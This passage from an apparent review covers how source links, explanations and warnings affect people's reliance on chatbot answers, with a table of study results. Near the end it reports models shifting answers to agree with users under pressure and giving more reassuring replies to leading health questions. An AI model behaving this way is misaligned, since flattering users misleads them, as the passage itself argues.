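Links to sources make an answer easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of links by asking 308 people two-option questions that most people get wrong. The model was right half the time, and its reply came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The last two columns of the table estimate how many questions people would get right with models of different accuracy, if they behaved as the participants did.

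| Reply | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Score if model is 50% accurate | Score if model is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 63% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 72% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 69% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 74% |

Sources alone made people agree with fewer wrong answers and more right ones, which few remedies achieve. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources alone are the best choice, by a small margin, for a model that is right half the time. When the model is right 90% of the time, adding an explanation is better because people's main mistake is rejecting right answers. Even then, they would score well below the 90% they could get by copying every answer.

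The links added about half a minute per question when the model was wrong and 11 seconds when it was right. They also made people more confident in their final answers, even when the model was wrong. Most of that confidence can't have come from checking, since 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. Kim and colleagues found that some people took the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility.

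People probably click on sources even less outside the laboratory. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened a source for about a quarter of the replies that had them, whereas Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI Overviews click through to check the summary. The links in Kim and colleagues' study were also real and relevant. Links that are poor or that people don't open may still make a reply seem more credible without helping people check it.

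### Warnings to verify

General warnings are the easiest remedy to add, and most chatbots already show one. In Bo and colleagues' trial, the reminder to verify was the only remedy that significantly improved the ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice, from 1.17 to 1.62. But it did so only on the logic task, which had just two questions. The researchers made 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, so one result that narrowly passes the usual test of significance could easily be luck.

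Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. For example, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how they used its advice on diagnoses. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, and in an earlier set of experiments they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. This makes sense, because someone who already knows that a model can be wrong learns nothing from a general warning but would benefit from knowing that it is weak on rare drugs.

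Ximenes (2026), in *Co-Construction Blindness and Asymmetric Epistemic Vulnerability in Human-LLM Interaction*, offers a different explanation. A warning to verify treats the user as an outside inspector of the model's output, even though the user's questions, tone and earlier messages helped shape it. Ximenes calls the failure to notice this "co-construction blindness" and says it does the most harm when influential people repeat what a model has told them. The main example is Richard Dawkins, who talked with Claude for three days and then published an essay concluding that it was conscious. Ximenes wants chatbots to tell users plainly that they co-author the answers.

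The paper doesn't test this, and one famous case can't show how common the problem is. Ximenes also quotes a model's statement that it had been too gentle about Dawkins because his work was in its training data. But the model produced that statement only after Ximenes accused it of being defensive, and models often change their answers to agree with the user under that kind of pressure.

Co-construction blindness also can't explain some of the weak results for warnings. Bo and colleagues wrote the advice in advance, so nothing participants typed could have affected it. The reminder still had no clear effect on how well participants used advice about the jars. A simpler explanation is that the reminder didn't tell participants which advice was wrong.

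The idea is more plausible for long conversations and leading questions. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) points out that patients may emphasise the symptoms that fit the diagnosis they prefer, which limits the information the model receives. Someone who writes "I've taken this painkiller for years, so it's fine with my blood thinner, right?" may get a more reassuring answer than someone who asks neutrally. If they then ask "Are you sure?" in the same chat, their first message can influence the second answer too. Asking a neutral question in a new chat would reduce this problem, and giving a pharmacist only the names and doses of the drugs would avoid it.
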